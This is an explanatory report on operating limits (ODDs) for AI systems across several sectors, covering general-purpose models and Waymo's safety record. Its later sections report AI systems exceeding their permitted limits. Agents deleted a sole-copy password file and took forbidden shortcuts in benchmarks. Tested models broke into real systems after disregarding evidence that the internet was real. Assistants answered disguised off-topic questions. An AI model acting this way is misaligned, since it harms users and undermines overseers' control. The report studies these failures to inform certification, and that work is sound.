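When AI assists or teams with people, a pilot or controller can step in if the system leaves its ODD. The guidance also calls for software that monitors the ODD and detects unfamiliar inputs. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft extension to "advanced automation", in which the responsible person may be remote or not present at all. Without a pilot on board, much more depends on the monitor. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for Asian and Pacific authorities in September suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for, and whether people could realistically perform their expected role in abnormal operations. PYCASX assumes that the pilot responds instantly, which would be hard to justify under the second question.

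### Rail: limits on one feature

DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), from the German standards body, adapts the idea to trains. It defines an ODD as an operational domain in which an "AI system, or feature thereof" is designed to function, so an ODD can cover a single camera function rather than the whole train. Its vocabulary uses the same broad classes as ISO's for road vehicles. The three example uses are obstacle detection, visual inspection for maintenance, and remote driving. For remote driving, the vocabulary focuses on sound because a driver in an office can't hear the train directly.

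DIN covers the ODD throughout the system's life, from the first operating concept to monitoring in service. It has separate steps for balancing the data and reducing the ODD. For example, a developer could reduce the ODD of a metro that runs entirely in tunnels by removing snow.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom, gives an example from outside the railway of limits on single features. It comes from Confiance.AI, a French programme on trustworthy industrial AI. A model examines photographs of welds for defects. Specialists set its domain as an acceptable range of brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a shift of up to 5 mm in the part's position within the picture.

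Software can check all of these limits on every photograph, and a factory can meet them by clamping the part and the camera in place. They are much harder to meet with a camera on the front of a train, because nobody can control the weather. The limits describe only how the picture was taken, so the check would pass a perfectly lit, straight and centred photograph of a weld in a new kind of steel, or of a kind of crack missing from the training data.

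Limits on inputs have not been enough to bring AI into safety-critical railway functions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways don't use it there yet, mainly because the required failure rates are so low. At the strictest safety level, a function must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. An obstacle detector that examines one image per second and gets 99.99% of them right would make an error about every three hours. That error rate is about 36 million times the limit for dangerous failures, although most of the errors would be harmless and a detector that combines successive images would do better.

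Railways have an advantage in enforcing such limits. The rails keep the train on its route, and conventional equipment controls where it may go and how fast. On the Copenhagen metro, the equipment that sets safe routes and controls speed meets the strictest safety level. An AI feature could work inside those protections, which don't depend on its judgement. They wouldn't protect a person on the track whom the feature failed to detect.

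Updating the model is also slow and expensive. When conditions drift away from the training data, engineers may have to retrain it and then revise and revalidate its ODD. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want rail to learn from cars and aerospace, where they believe engineers already have explicit requirements for AI in safety-critical systems. This seems too generous to aviation, where Werner and colleagues found no certification process available either.

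### Medicine: limits on patients and users

A medical device's intended use states what the device is for, in which patients, with what equipment and in what setting. The manufacturer proposes the intended use, and the regulator judges whether the evidence supports it. One example is IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. It detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness, and was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

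The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly, and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The software could use images only from the Topcon NW400 camera. It was meant for ordinary clinics, where staff without eye training would take the pictures. The result was either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to test again in 12 months, unless the images were too poor to judge.

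In 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues described the trial behind the authorisation. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in the United States. Existing clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes operated the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded those images without seeing the software's results. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621.

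After adjustment for the trial's recruitment of extra high-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the target. The software could judge the images of 96.1% of the patients whose eyes the reading centre could grade.

The trial closely matched the intended use, with the same kind of patients, camera and staff. This is probably the best feature of the medical approach, and few ODDs for road vehicles have been tested so directly. But the trial provides little evidence about other kinds of patients. In a 2021 study, Wolf and colleagues tried the device on 310 people aged 5 to 21 at a children's diabetes centre. The specificity was 79.3%. The sensitivity was 85.7%, but the device had detected six of only seven cases, so the confidence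 interval ran from 42% to nearly 100%.

In the adult trial, about 73% of positive results were correct. Among the young patients, those rates imply six correct positives and about 61 false ones, so only 9% were correct. As with the shuttle monitor's false alarms, most of the drop comes from rarity, because few children have the disease. Even if the test had been as specific as it was in adults, only 18% of positives would have been correct. A referral for a needless eye examination does limited harm, and the test also benefits young patients. In a randomised trial that Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, all the young patients offered the AI test on the spot completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist as usual.

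Other retinopathy systems have also done worse outside the conditions their makers chose. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms from five companies, not including the maker of IDx-DR, on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Beede and colleagues (2020) followed a Google system in Thai clinics, where it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to grade. Some nurses were photographing eyes in rooms they couldn't darken. The quality check worked as intended, but patients whose images it rejected had to make the trip to a specialist elsewhere that the test was supposed to spare them.

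Medicine relies heavily on people to enforce its limits. The software can reject a blurred image, but it can't tell from the image whether a patient is pregnant. American law restricts how a manufacturer may promote a device, but doctors may generally use an authorised device outside its stated use if they judge it right for the patient. A doctor can override the limit for one patient in this way, which a passenger in a robotaxi can't do. This can help patients whom the trial left out, but the evidence behind the authorisation doesn't cover them.

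### Shipping: limits on waters and control

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships, the MASS Code. It sets goals and leaves designers to show how a ship meets them. The limit is an "operational envelope", which defines the conditions in which the ship can work and the modes of control for each. A ship might steer itself in open water, be controlled from shore near a port, and need a crew on board to dock. Whether a ship is inside its envelope can therefore depend on whether an operator is controlling it, as well as on where it is.

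The owner and designers draft the envelope, supported by a risk assessment. The country whose flag the ship flies approves the envelope, though a classification society (a private body that inspects ships) often does much of the technical work. Coastal states can add conditions in their own waters. The ship has to detect when it can't stay within the envelope and then enter a planned fallback state. A human master remains responsible for the ship but doesn't have to be on board.

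Choosing a fallback state for a ship is difficult because ships take a long distance to stop and don't stay in place afterwards. IMO's manoeuvring standard generally allows 15 ship lengths for an emergency stop, or 4.5 km for a 300 m ship. Once stopped, the ship drifts with the wind and current. It can anchor in shallow water, but in a busy channel it may be safer to keep moving slowly. The envelope therefore needs different fallbacks for different parts of the voyage.

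A short, fixed route makes operating limits much easier to set. The Norwegian electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* was built to carry fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, about seven nautical miles away. Its designers could study the whole route, including the berths. Even so, the ship entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board while its operators worked towards autonomy.

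In 2025, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee scheduled a voluntary version of the code for adoption in May 2026, to be followed by a period of gathering experience. The committee aimed to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. So in 2026 no ship had to follow the code under international rules, and owners still needed permission from national authorities under rules written for crewed ships.

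### How the limits fail

| Sector | What the limit covers | Who sets it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The system's operating conditions; the network's data | The developer, subject to EASA's approval | Monitors, pilots and controllers |
| Rail | The conditions for one AI system or feature | The developer and railway specialists | Input checks; conventional train protection |
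| Medicine | Patients, equipment and setting | The manufacturer, subject to the FDA's authorisation | Image checks; clinic staff |
| Shipping | Waters, conditions and mode of control | The owner and designers, subject to the flag state's approval | The ship's software, shore operators and the master |

In every sector, the developer drafts the first version of the limit and so has an interest in where it is set. The consequences of a limit failing differ more, and they depend less on the sector than on whether the limit concerns inputs, users or place.

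A limit on inputs is easy to automate. The weld inspector can measure the rotation of every photograph, and the retinopathy software can refuse every blurred one. People quickly notice when such a check is too strict, because rejected images pile up and patients have to wait, but they may not notice when it is too loose. An image of a ten-year-old's retina can be as sharp as an adult's, so it passes the check and produces a result that looks like any other. Tightening the quality check won't fix this, because the image is already sharp enough.

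Limits on users and patients fail when people don't keep to them, often for good reasons. A nurse may use a device meant for patients 22 and older on a 17-year-old who would otherwise go unexamined, or a pilot may take five seconds to respond, as people do, when the limit assumes a faster response. The device could ask for a date of birth and refuse younger patients, but this would only work if someone entered the right date, and no similar check would make a pilot respond faster. Regulators need records of who actually uses the system and on whom. Without them, a device may be used for years mostly outside the conditions it was tested in while its error log looks normal.

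A limit on place is simple to check, but conditions there can change while the coordinates stay the same, as with the shuttle's geofence. If a new ferry service starts crossing the container ship's route, the ship is still where its approval allows, but the traffic no longer matches the risk assessment. Someone has to survey the route again and decide whether the approval still holds.

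## Can a general-purpose model be certified by domain?

A retinopathy device accepts one kind of photograph and is used to answer one question about it, whereas a general-purpose language model accepts any text and will attempt almost any task. Nothing in the model's design suggests a list of operating conditions. ISO could write a vocabulary of operating conditions for road vehicles because all driving involves attributes such as road surface and weather. The equivalent attributes of a typed request are much less obvious.

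The users also choose the task. A shuttle's passengers can't direct it across a field, but someone using a chat assistant can switch from planning a holiday to asking about a drug dose in one sentence. If the model is an agent with tools such as a mailbox, a search engine or a command line, its operating conditions also include everything those tools can reach.

### A domain for each use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed defining a separate operational design domain for each use of a general-purpose model. Khlaaf argues that evaluating such a model for every conceivable task is intractable, so each intended use needs its own risk assessment, even if the same model serves them all. Similarly, aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not a "generic" vehicle for all purposes.

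The proposal replaces roads and weather with five categories. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which treatment to continue. The assistant works from the patient's record, and a hospital doctor corrects and signs the draft. The details and limits below are invented.

| Category | What it covers | In the letter assistant | A limit the hospital might set |
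|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Letters for adults leaving general medical wards | No children or maternity patients |
| Users and agents | People who build, operate or feel the effects of the system | The signing doctor, the patient, the family doctor | Only a doctor who treated the patient may sign |
| Vector | The parts through which harm can arise | Scanned notes, the medicines list, the model, the "send" button | No handwritten scans; the assistant can't send letters |
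| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Patients who speak little of the staff's language, whose notes may be thinner | No use for a language group until tests include it |
| Assets | What the operator must protect | Confidential records, staff time | Access to one patient's record at a time |

The assessors then work through combinations of these categories and ask what could go wrong. Each hazard gets a row in a table, with its trigger, likely effects, a severity from 1 to 4 and a frequency from A to E. For example, doctors might stop a patient's blood thinner on the third day because of a bleed, but the draft copies the drug from the admission notes into the list of medicines to continue. This could kill the patient, so the severity is 1, the highest. The hospital might respond by having ordinary software copy the list from the pharmacy system, and then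 score the row again.

The scores are rough. In one of Khlaaf's examples, an "occasional" hazard has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If wrong letters were an "occasional" hazard, a hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year would send between 20 and 2,000 wrong ones. The paper leaves estimating likelihoods to future work, so the table can help a hospital decide which hazard to tackle first but can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

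Khlaaf also separates safety from doing what the user intended. If a doctor asks for a one-page letter and the assistant drops a pending test result to make it fit, the assistant has followed its instructions and still put the patient at risk. A test that only measured whether doctors got the letters they asked for would not detect that risk.

The five categories differ from those of a vehicle ODD. A sensor can measure rainfall and compare it with a limit, but "race" and "end user" are reminders to consider whom the system might fail, with no limit for the system to cross. The scheme is therefore more useful for finding hazards than for drawing a boundary. It doesn't supply the limits in the last column of the table, so the hospital would have to work them out itself.

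Software can easily enforce some of those limits, such as the ward, the patient's age and whose record the assistant may open. Limits on the record's content are harder to enforce. The hospital might want to exclude every record whose notes contradict each other about medicines, but software would have to interpret the notes to find them, which is the task that may go wrong. As with the shuttle and black ice, a measurable stand-in may help. The hospital could allow drafting only if a pharmacist has checked the medicines list in the past 24 hours, though this would also delay some letters whose records were consistent.

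### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, judges high-risk systems by their "intended purpose", which is close to a domain for each use. The provider specifies this purpose, along with the context and conditions of use, in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, much as a manufacturer specifies a medical device's intended use. The provider must manage the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, test the system against its purpose, and tell customers about its limits. The EU is phasing these rules in.

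A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside body's assessment, such as a medical device, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The letter assistant's status therefore depends heavily on what its maker says it is for. It may not count as a medical device if it only arranges existing notes into a letter, but it probably does if it recommends a dose, even if the model is the same. This gives makers a reason to describe their products modestly. But sales material also counts, so a maker can't advertise dosing advice and disclaim it in the manual.

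A general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess, so the Act gives its provider separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Meeting these duties does not show that the model is fit for a particular use, such as writing discharge letters. The provider has to document the model, tell the companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models also have to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

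When a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, it becomes the provider of that system and is responsible for all of it, including behaviour it did not create and may be unable to inspect. The Act calls for a written agreement under which suppliers give the company the information and technical access it needs. A hospital can also become a provider. If it uses a chatbot sold for office work to run emergency triage, the change of purpose makes the system high-risk, and the provider's duties pass to the hospital.

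The main strength of this arrangement is that the assessment happens where the conditions of use are known. It works less well when the model changes. The company that makes the letter assistant may rent its model from a supplier that releases a replacement every few months. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. It isn't always clear whether a new version of the model qualifies.

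### Guarantees that depend on the domain

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the ODD a more formal role in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May on agents that run on language models. The paper defines the ODD as a certified subset of all the world states an agent could meet, where a world state describes the agent's surroundings at one moment. The ODD covers permissions and social rules as well as physical conditions, sensors and time of day. For example, a robot may be able to drive down a hospital corridor but still be outside its ODD because the hospital bars robots from that corridor at certain hours.

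The paper uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a system has a contract to guarantee a result if its assumption holds. The next part then assumes that result. In the paper's example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if they need it.

1. The user layer assumes that an authorised caregiver gave the instruction. It guarantees that the robot's plan includes only permitted rooms and breaks no policy, such as the ban on cameras in bathrooms.
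2. The operational layer assumes a plan of that kind. It estimates the world state from sensor data and compares it with the ODD. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so it blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so it sets a speed limit. It guarantees that the robot acts only inside the ODD.
3. The functional layer assumes that the robot is inside the ODD and within the speed limit. It guarantees that the robot hits nobody and limits the force of its arm when it hands over a glass.

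If the robot leaves the ODD without detecting it, the functional layer's guarantee no longer applies. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single filter can't replace the three layers because the information they need arrives at different times. For example, a filter that checks the caregiver's instruction in the morning can't detect a procedure that begins in Room 15 after lunch.

Each guarantee holds only with some probability. The paper's illustrative figures are 95% for the user layer, 90% for the operational layer and 92% for the functional layer. In the worst case, the failures never coincide, so their probabilities add up to 5 + 10 + 8 = 23%, and all three guarantees hold 77% of the time. A certifier who knew how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded could multiply those rates instead. With rates of 95%, 94% and 96%, the result is about 86%.

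Another of the paper's formulas is wrong, and a certifier who relied on it would overstate the system's safety. The formula adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together to the 77%, and the paper presents the result, 83.0%, as a lower bound. But the exact value, which the paper calculates from the same figures, is only 82.6%. The formula gives an upper bound, which exceeds the exact value by the 0.4% chance that all three layers fail at once.

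The bigger question is whether anyone can check that the agent is inside its ODD. The operational layer returns a yes or no based on its *estimate* of the world. The same estimate always produces the same result, which helps an auditor, but a wrong estimate will also produce the same wrong result every time. The letter assistant's estimate comes from the patient's record instead of sensors. Suppose a consultant stops the blood thinner at the bedside and nobody enters the change until evening. At noon the record is complete and consistent but wrong, and checking the record alone won't reveal the error. If this happens in 2% of discharges, 400 of the hospital's 20,000 letters each year will be based on a wrong record, even with a perfect checker.

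A language model could judge the conditions that depend on free text, such as whether the notes contradict each other. But if the same model also drafts the letter, one misreading can lead it to write a bad letter and then approve it. To address this, Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models, or checks that don't rely on a language model, in different layers. They concede that leading models share much of their training data, that every new version of the model requires new probability estimates, and that no existing statistical method fully handles agents whose every step depends on the previous ones. A certifier can therefore use the contracts to see clearly what must be proved, but doesn't yet have a reliable way to prove it.

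Sometimes the assumed boundary does not exist. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during testing. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, partly because they tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real.

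### Do assistants stay on topic?

The easiest way to restrict a model to a domain is to describe the domain in the instructions it receives before each conversation. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for medical scheduling and one for banking. They asked each assistant questions within its purpose and 3,351 unrelated factual questions, then had another model disguise the unrelated questions as the assistant's normal business.

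| Model | Accepted proper questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These models are now old, and the best of them already did well. But a hospital that had tried only the plain questions would have thought GPT-5 and Qwen-3 about as reliable as Gemini. The disguised questions came from a deliberate attack, but honest users can ask similar ones. A doctor who asks the letter assistant to "complete the advice section" with a suitable dose is asking a prescribing question as part of a request for a letter.

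Reminders helped some models and made others worse. When Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question telling the model to return to its instructions, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of the disguised questions instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of the proper ones. With the same sentence, Gemma-3 (27B) accepted only 37% of proper questions, down from 74%. One failure could also make later ones in the same conversation more likely. Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question.

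Bensalem and colleagues cite this benchmark to support their 90% for the operational layer. They report that "frontier LLMs" miss 12.24% of direct out-of-domain questions and 70.72% of disguised ones. The 12.24% is the average for three open-weight models, and the leading closed models did much better. For the same three models, disguising the questions raised the failure rate by 70.72 percentage points, to 83%. The mistake comes from the text of Lei and colleagues' paper, whose results table gives the correct values. Refusing a history question is also a different skill from detecting that Room 15 is closed, so the benchmark provides little support for the 90%.

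### Do agents stay within their authority?

An agent can stay on topic and still do more than its user allowed. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using 500 harmless requests and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products they tested deleted the password file.

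Some of Qu and colleagues' prompts included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. When they removed only that paragraph, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Written limits therefore work quite well, but a certifier who tests only with carefully written limits will underestimate how often the agent oversteps for hurried users. The software around the model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. This supports Khlaaf's case for assessing each deployment, because a certificate for the model alone would have covered both extremes.

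The wording of a request also has a large effect on how much data a model consults. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 720 requests in eight fields, including healthcare and banking, and counted the data sources each model consulted. A patient who asks about the next appointment needs one lookup, but an agent may also fetch the medicines list and the laboratory results. On average, the models made between 1.2 and 2.4 times as many lookups as the request required. They made almost no extra lookups when the request was precise, but 2.7 times the necessary number when it was vague. Counting every unnecessary lookup as excess is a strict standard, since some users would welcome the extra information. "Draft the discharge letter" would probably count as vague, and the doctor can't easily make it precise, because finding out which parts of the record matter is much of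 the work.

The broadest evidence comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested four recent models in three software frameworks on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Every task had a permitted way to finish, but the agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, settings and framework. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents took forbidden actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

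Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, the framework and the type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, since a cautious run may include both more questions and fewer oversteps. The simulated user also answered every question patiently, whereas a doctor who gets ten questions per letter may soon approve them all without reading.

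More capable models are not necessarily better at staying within permitted limits. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. The most capable models took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs and took a forbidden step in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick took one in only 3%, largely because it did very little, completing just 27% of its runs.

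These rates are far higher than a hospital should expect in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if trial models overstepped in at least two of eight attempts. People who checked 20 of the tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. However, at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without overstepping, so most of the violations were avoidable.

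These benchmarks left the forbidden actions technically possible to see what the agents would do. A hospital can instead limit the letter assistant to one patient's record, with no mailbox or internet connection, so that even a model that tries to do more than it was asked can't open another patient's file. This part of the domain works like a geofence, and a certifier can test it without predicting the model's behaviour.

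Access controls can't determine how the assistant uses what it is allowed to read. The assistant may need a psychiatric note to explain why a patient takes a certain medicine, but the patient may not want the rest of that note in the letter. The hospital has to rely on the model and the doctor who signs the letter to keep it out. If one draft in 200 contains a serious mistake, the doctor has to catch it among 199 sound ones.

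## Should AI decisions be confined to defined domains?

The hospital shuttle stays in its depot on cold, dry mornings, and the letter assistant may have to wait for a pharmacist to check the medicines list. Limits like these make the systems less useful every week, so there ought to be good reasons for them.

The main reason to confine AI decisions to defined domains is that a bounded claim can be tested. A few years of data from a fleet of self-driving cars can show whether they injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the surface streets of Phoenix, but nobody could design a trial for the claim that a car "drives safely".

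A written limit also helps to settle who is responsible for an accident. If the shuttle hits a cyclist in light rain, it was operating in conditions its maker had said it could handle. If the accident happens in snow, the operator had sent the shuttle out despite the maker's stated limit. The law still has to assign liability to one of them. The Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, assumes that the EU's future rules for vehicles made in unlimited series will cover only specific uses and limited environments, as the small-series rules do. Even so, it found that authorities and industry were uncertain about responsibility, and concluded that Sweden needs its own rules on liability and use.

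People can also plan around a limit they know about. A town that knows its shuttle won't run in snow can keep a minibus ready. Assisted driving is moving away from such limits. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (Avenoso, 2026) describes new cars that steer, brake and overtake without input from the driver, now that UN rules have effectively removed many of the old restrictions. The driver has to supervise such a car almost everywhere, without a short list of the places where it is likely to fail.

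Finally, a maker can widen a domain as evidence comes in. In June 2026, Waymo added Atlanta to its published safety comparison as the fifth area with enough miles (Waymo, 2026). A regulator can also shrink a domain. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, California withdrew permission to drive on freeways but still allowed the cars on city streets. With a single permit for all driving, the state would have had to tolerate the problem or stop the whole service.

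### What Waymo's record measures

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, its cars had about 182 such crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected of human drivers. They had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, 95% fewer than the 58 expected. Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

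The human crash rate is harder to estimate than Waymo's. Waymo starts with police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. If two drivers collide after 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, and a fleet's own record gives the per-driver rate. Waymo also adjusts for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. The adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

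The last step matches the streets. Crash rates vary a great deal within a city, and a taxi fleet goes where its passengers are. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a paper by Waymo's own researchers, adjust for this by weighting the human crash rate in each part of the city by the fleet's share of miles there:

benchmark = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Here r₁ is the human crash rate in the first part of the city and w₁ is the fraction of the fleet's miles in that part. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. A fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5. If the fleet has one crash per million miles, its rate is 64% below the citywide human rate and 80% below the matched one.

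The mileage data are annual averages, so this method does not match the time of day, even though driving is more dangerous late at night. In July, Waymo (2026) published a study that matched place, day of the week and hour over 127 million miles. It found 359 fewer injury crashes, or 2.8 fewer per million miles. The larger comparison gives 3.1 fewer, so the hours when the cars drive probably explain little of the reduction.

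Waymo's human average includes distracted, tired and drunk drivers, as TechSpot points out, and so does the EU's benchmark for approval. Sober, attentive drivers would have to crash at less than 18% of the average rate to match Waymo's cars. Some may well manage that, though they can do little to stop other people from hitting them.

Outside researchers have found smaller but still large reductions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo reports 84% fewer *injury* crashes in Austin through June 2026. Both findings can be right, since the institute also counted minor crashes and its data end before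 most of Waymo's driving in Austin.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. If one type of crash falls by more than the total, it should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. The paper reports that its results are consistent with earlier work in which Waymo's intersection crashes fell most. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had 169, so this type makes up nearly half of the cars' injury crashes. However, a study of shares can't show how often any company's cars crash.

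A confined fleet's good safety record doesn't show that confinement made it safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless fleets in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark and Cruise's crashed significantly more often, although both companies worked within limits in the same city. The limits did make it possible to measure this difference.

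### Why the figure does not carry over to new places

The 82% is an average over five areas, and it would be different if Waymo had divided its driving among them differently. These are the figures for injury crashes per million miles:

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
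| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less from place to place than the human rate, so the percentage reduction in crashes depends heavily on how dangerous human driving is in each area. San Francisco accounted for 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes human drivers would have had. In a quiet town where people had only 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, a car with Waymo's average rate would be slightly worse than the drivers it replaced, though Waymo's rate might also be lower there.

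Some conditions are missing from the record. None of the five areas gets appreciable snow, for example. Freeways need a separate comparison, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for it. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, told Autonomous Vehicle International that "meaningful safety assessment must be context-specific", and named region, infrastructure and time of day as the factors that matter.

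Insurers must price this uncertainty before a fleet has driven in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 Waymo crashes of any severity from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The method describes each city by features such as its road network, population density and past crashes, and gives the most weight to data from similar cities. On these features, Boston resembles San Francisco, while Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix.

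The model predicts 1.2 crashes per million miles for Boston, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3. For Miami it predicts 0.7, with an interval from 0.05 to 11.3, so the top of the range is about 250 times the bottom. The central predictions look too low, since the four known cities had between 2.9 and 10.2 crashes per million miles. This is probably because the predictions seem to leave out the effect of the software version that did most of the driving, which multiplies the crash rate by about six in the model.

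The width of the intervals is more informative. Jang also hid each known city's crashes in turn and predicted them from the other three cities. Assuming one common rate for all cities worked very badly. Models that let the rate vary by city did much better, but no measure of similarity between cities clearly beat the others. In simulations, the model's measure of similarity needed about twelve cities to reliably outperform a simpler one. With only four, an insurer can't confidently tell whether to use San Francisco's data to help predict Boston's crashes.

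Waymo decides when a new city is ready through its safety case, not its crash record in earlier cities. It treats the crash record as a later check on whether that process works. Atlanta was a fair test because it has its own road layouts and traffic patterns. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the cars had 86% fewer injury crashes over their first 5.4 million miles there. This is good evidence about the company's judgement in cities like those it has already chosen, but a city with icy winters would test that judgement in a new way.

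### The case against

Critics of confinement object that the maker draws the boundary and can move it until the system passes. Suppose the shuttle's maker divides its domain into 20 parts, and the shuttle is equally unreliable in all of them, averaging one failure per part during testing. By chance, about seven parts will show no failures. If the maker drops the other thirteen, the remaining domain will have no recorded failures, even though the shuttle is still as likely to fail there as it was in the full domain.

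If a maker draws the domain's boundary to suit its test results, an authority can catch this by requiring new tests after the boundary is fixed. Makers also lose customers when they shrink a domain, and a town can refuse a hospital shuttle that runs too rarely to be useful. These checks work better against cheating than against neglect, because a maker may honestly leave out the streets that are hardest to serve. The people who live there will then wait longest for any benefit the system brings.

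Crash records help answer another objection, that nobody can list everything in an open world, as the wet leaves showed. Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles among things that nobody had listed, and their crash record includes any injury crash that resulted. The record therefore tests the cars in unlisted conditions too, in proportion to how often those conditions occur. It reveals little about events so rare that they haven't happened yet, or about streets that have changed since.

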